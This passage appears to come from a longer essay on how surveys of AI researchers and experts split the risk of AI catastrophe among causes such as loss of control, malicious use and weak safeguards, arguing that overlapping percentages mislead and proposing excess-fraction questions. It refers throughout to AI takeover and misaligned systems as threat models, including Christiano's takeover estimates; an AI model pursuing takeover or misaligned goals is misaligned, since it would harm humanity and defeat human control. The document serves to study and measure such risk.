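AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

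| What causes the outcome | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

Every catastrophe caused by an inability to control advanced AI is also caused by advances in AI, so the outcome in the last row cannot be more probable than the one in the first. Yet the last outcome's median was twice as high. Dividing it by the first outcome's median would imply that loss of control accounts for 200% of the risk.

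Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. People also tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, explains that the group uses several wordings because answers are sensitive to framing. She considers a median of at least 5% robust, partly because researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. That is a reasonable defence of the total, but it doesn't help to divide the risk among causes.

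AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. The mean across all three wordings was 18.2%.

The researchers also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. About 70% said that dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. These ratings don't show whether the researchers consider misuse the larger source of catastrophic risk. A researcher could rate both scenarios as extremely concerning, and could worry more about a likely attack that kills thousands than about an unlikely event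 that kills everyone.

#### What the critics say

Some researchers reject these questions altogether. Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace replies that there should be at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

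Van Erven's complaint matters most for attribution, because respondents with no mechanism in mind cannot say how much removing one would reduce the risk. But naming a mechanism in the question isn't enough. The wording that named one, the inability to control AI, produced the impossible share of 200%. A valid share would require the same people to answer both the question that names the mechanism and the one that doesn't.

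Other ways of asking give very different impressions. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question, but a researcher could name a different main concern and still put the risk at 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer to a reworded version of the general question was between 40% and 60%. Those people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the difference.

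### Surveys from 2026

More recent surveys cover more causes, but they don't produce excess fractions either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts read each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the probability that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and many outcomes that meet that threshold would fall far short of an AI catastrophe as defined here.

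Eighteen of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures. Those probabilities sum to at least 180%, which has no useful meaning because the risks overlap. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85%. If they were mostly the same few events under different names, it could be close to 21.5%, the probability for "AI possessing dangerous capabilities".

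The entries on the list overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Their definition of dangerous capabilities covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so it is a component of many pies. "Competitive dynamics", another entry, makes unsafe releases more likely. The list therefore mixes single components with whole pies.

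The experts also estimated the risks in a future with pragmatic mitigations, where only five stayed above 10%. These estimates come closer to showing what removing a cause would achieve, but they reflect the combined effect of all the mitigations, so a funder choosing between two of them would learn little.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts also named their top three concerns, and 26.8% of them named weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. If everyone named three, the percentages for all 24 risks sum to 300%. The 26.8% is therefore a share of experts, not a share of the risk.

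Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Each model also had to choose one primary cause, although the prompt acknowledged that causes can interact. Loss of control received 88% of the answers, a race between developers or states 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use about 0%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys.

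Even if the respondents were excellent forecasters, 88% would not be misalignment's share of the risk. Suppose every respondent accepted the four-component example and had to choose between misalignment, with an excess fraction of 60%, and a malicious group, with 40%. All of them would choose misalignment, so the result would be 100% to 0%. If weak safeguards, with 76%, were also an option, all of them would choose that instead, and misalignment would get 0%.

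### How to read a split

Before using a percentage from a survey or from one person's estimates, a reader can ask four things about it:

1. Can one catastrophe fall under two of the options?
2. What must have happened already, and by what date does the catastrophe have to occur?
3. Where does a catastrophe go if it needed both a misaligned system and a malicious group?
4. How far would the total risk fall if the named factor were absent and nothing else changed?

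In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published a detailed breakdown of his own estimates of AI risk. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Part of the 46% | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
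| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

The three parts don't overlap, because each later row adds only what the earlier rows leave out. Some of his other figures do overlap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists a 20% chance that most humans die, of which 11 points come from AI takeover. Adding this 20% to the 22% chance of takeover would count those 11 points twice. The chance of at least one of the two is 31%.

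His 46% is conditional on someone having built powerful AI, whereas the percentages from Carlier and his colleagues are conditional on a catastrophe. The 46% is also not an overall risk by a fixed date. The list of numbers has no rule for mixed cases. If terrorists helped an AI system take over, the catastrophe would naturally be counted under takeover, which would hide the terrorists' role.

Takeover makes up 22 of the 46 percentage points of risk in Christiano's estimate, or 48%, but preventing every takeover might not remove 48% of the risk. Futures without a takeover make up 78 points, and 24 of those, about 31%, go wrong for other reasons. If the futures saved from takeover went wrong at the same rate, about 7 of the 22 points would still end badly. The total risk would fall from 46% to about 31%, which gives takeover an excess fraction of 33%. Christiano might expect those futures to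 go better or worse than the rest, but we can't tell from his published numbers.

Christiano may no longer hold these numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### Questions that would reveal the overlap

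Researchers could ask for excess fractions directly. Each respondent would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as things stand, then again assuming one or two factors were absent and nothing else had changed. Someone who accepted the four-component example would give these answers.

| What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ... | Answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| as things stand? | 20% | |
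| if every AI system were aligned? | 8% | 12 points |
| if no group with access to AI intended mass harm? | 12% | 8 points |
| if safeguards were strong everywhere? | 4.8% | 15.2 points |
| if every system were aligned and safeguards were strong? | 0% | 20 points |
| if safeguards were strong and no such group had access? | 0% | 20 points |
| if every system were aligned and no such group had access? | 0% | 20 points |

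Alignment alone would remove 12 points and strong safeguards alone would remove 15.2, a total of 27.2, but together they would remove only 20. The 7.2-point difference shows that many catastrophes need both misalignment and weak safeguards. For safeguards and malicious groups, the difference is 3.2 points.

For misalignment and malicious groups, the separate reductions add up to exactly the 20 points that removing both achieves. As before, this is because catastrophes that removing either factor alone would avert happen to be exactly as common as those that only removing both would avert. The answers to questions about single factors and pairs give only the difference between these two frequencies.

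One more question would separate the two groups. Respondents would assume that a catastrophe had occurred and divide 100% among five possibilities. The columns show the answers for two pairs of factors.

| What would have prevented the catastrophe? | Misalignment and a malicious group | Misalignment and weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing misalignment, but not removing the other factor | 48% | 12% |
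| Removing the other factor, but not removing misalignment | 28% | 28% |
| Removing either one | 12% | 48% |
| Only removing both | 12% | 12% |
| Not even removing both | 0% | 0% |

These options can't overlap, and it is clear where mixed cases belong. Adding the first and third rows gives misalignment's excess fraction, 60% in both columns. The last row is zero in this example, but real respondents would need it because "other scenarios" had the highest median in the 2020 survey, and some of those scenarios might involve neither factor.

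The questions would be hard to answer. As with Ord's question about peace, a respondent could lower her estimate too far, so the instructions would have to say that companies and governments are otherwise the same. They would also have to define "aligned" and "strong safeguards". AI Impacts tests its questions by having people talk aloud about how they understand them, which would be a good way to find out whether people can hold the rest of the world fixed. The same respondents should answer every question, and the researchers should calculate each person's fractions before averaging them, since medians from different groups can produce shares of 200%.
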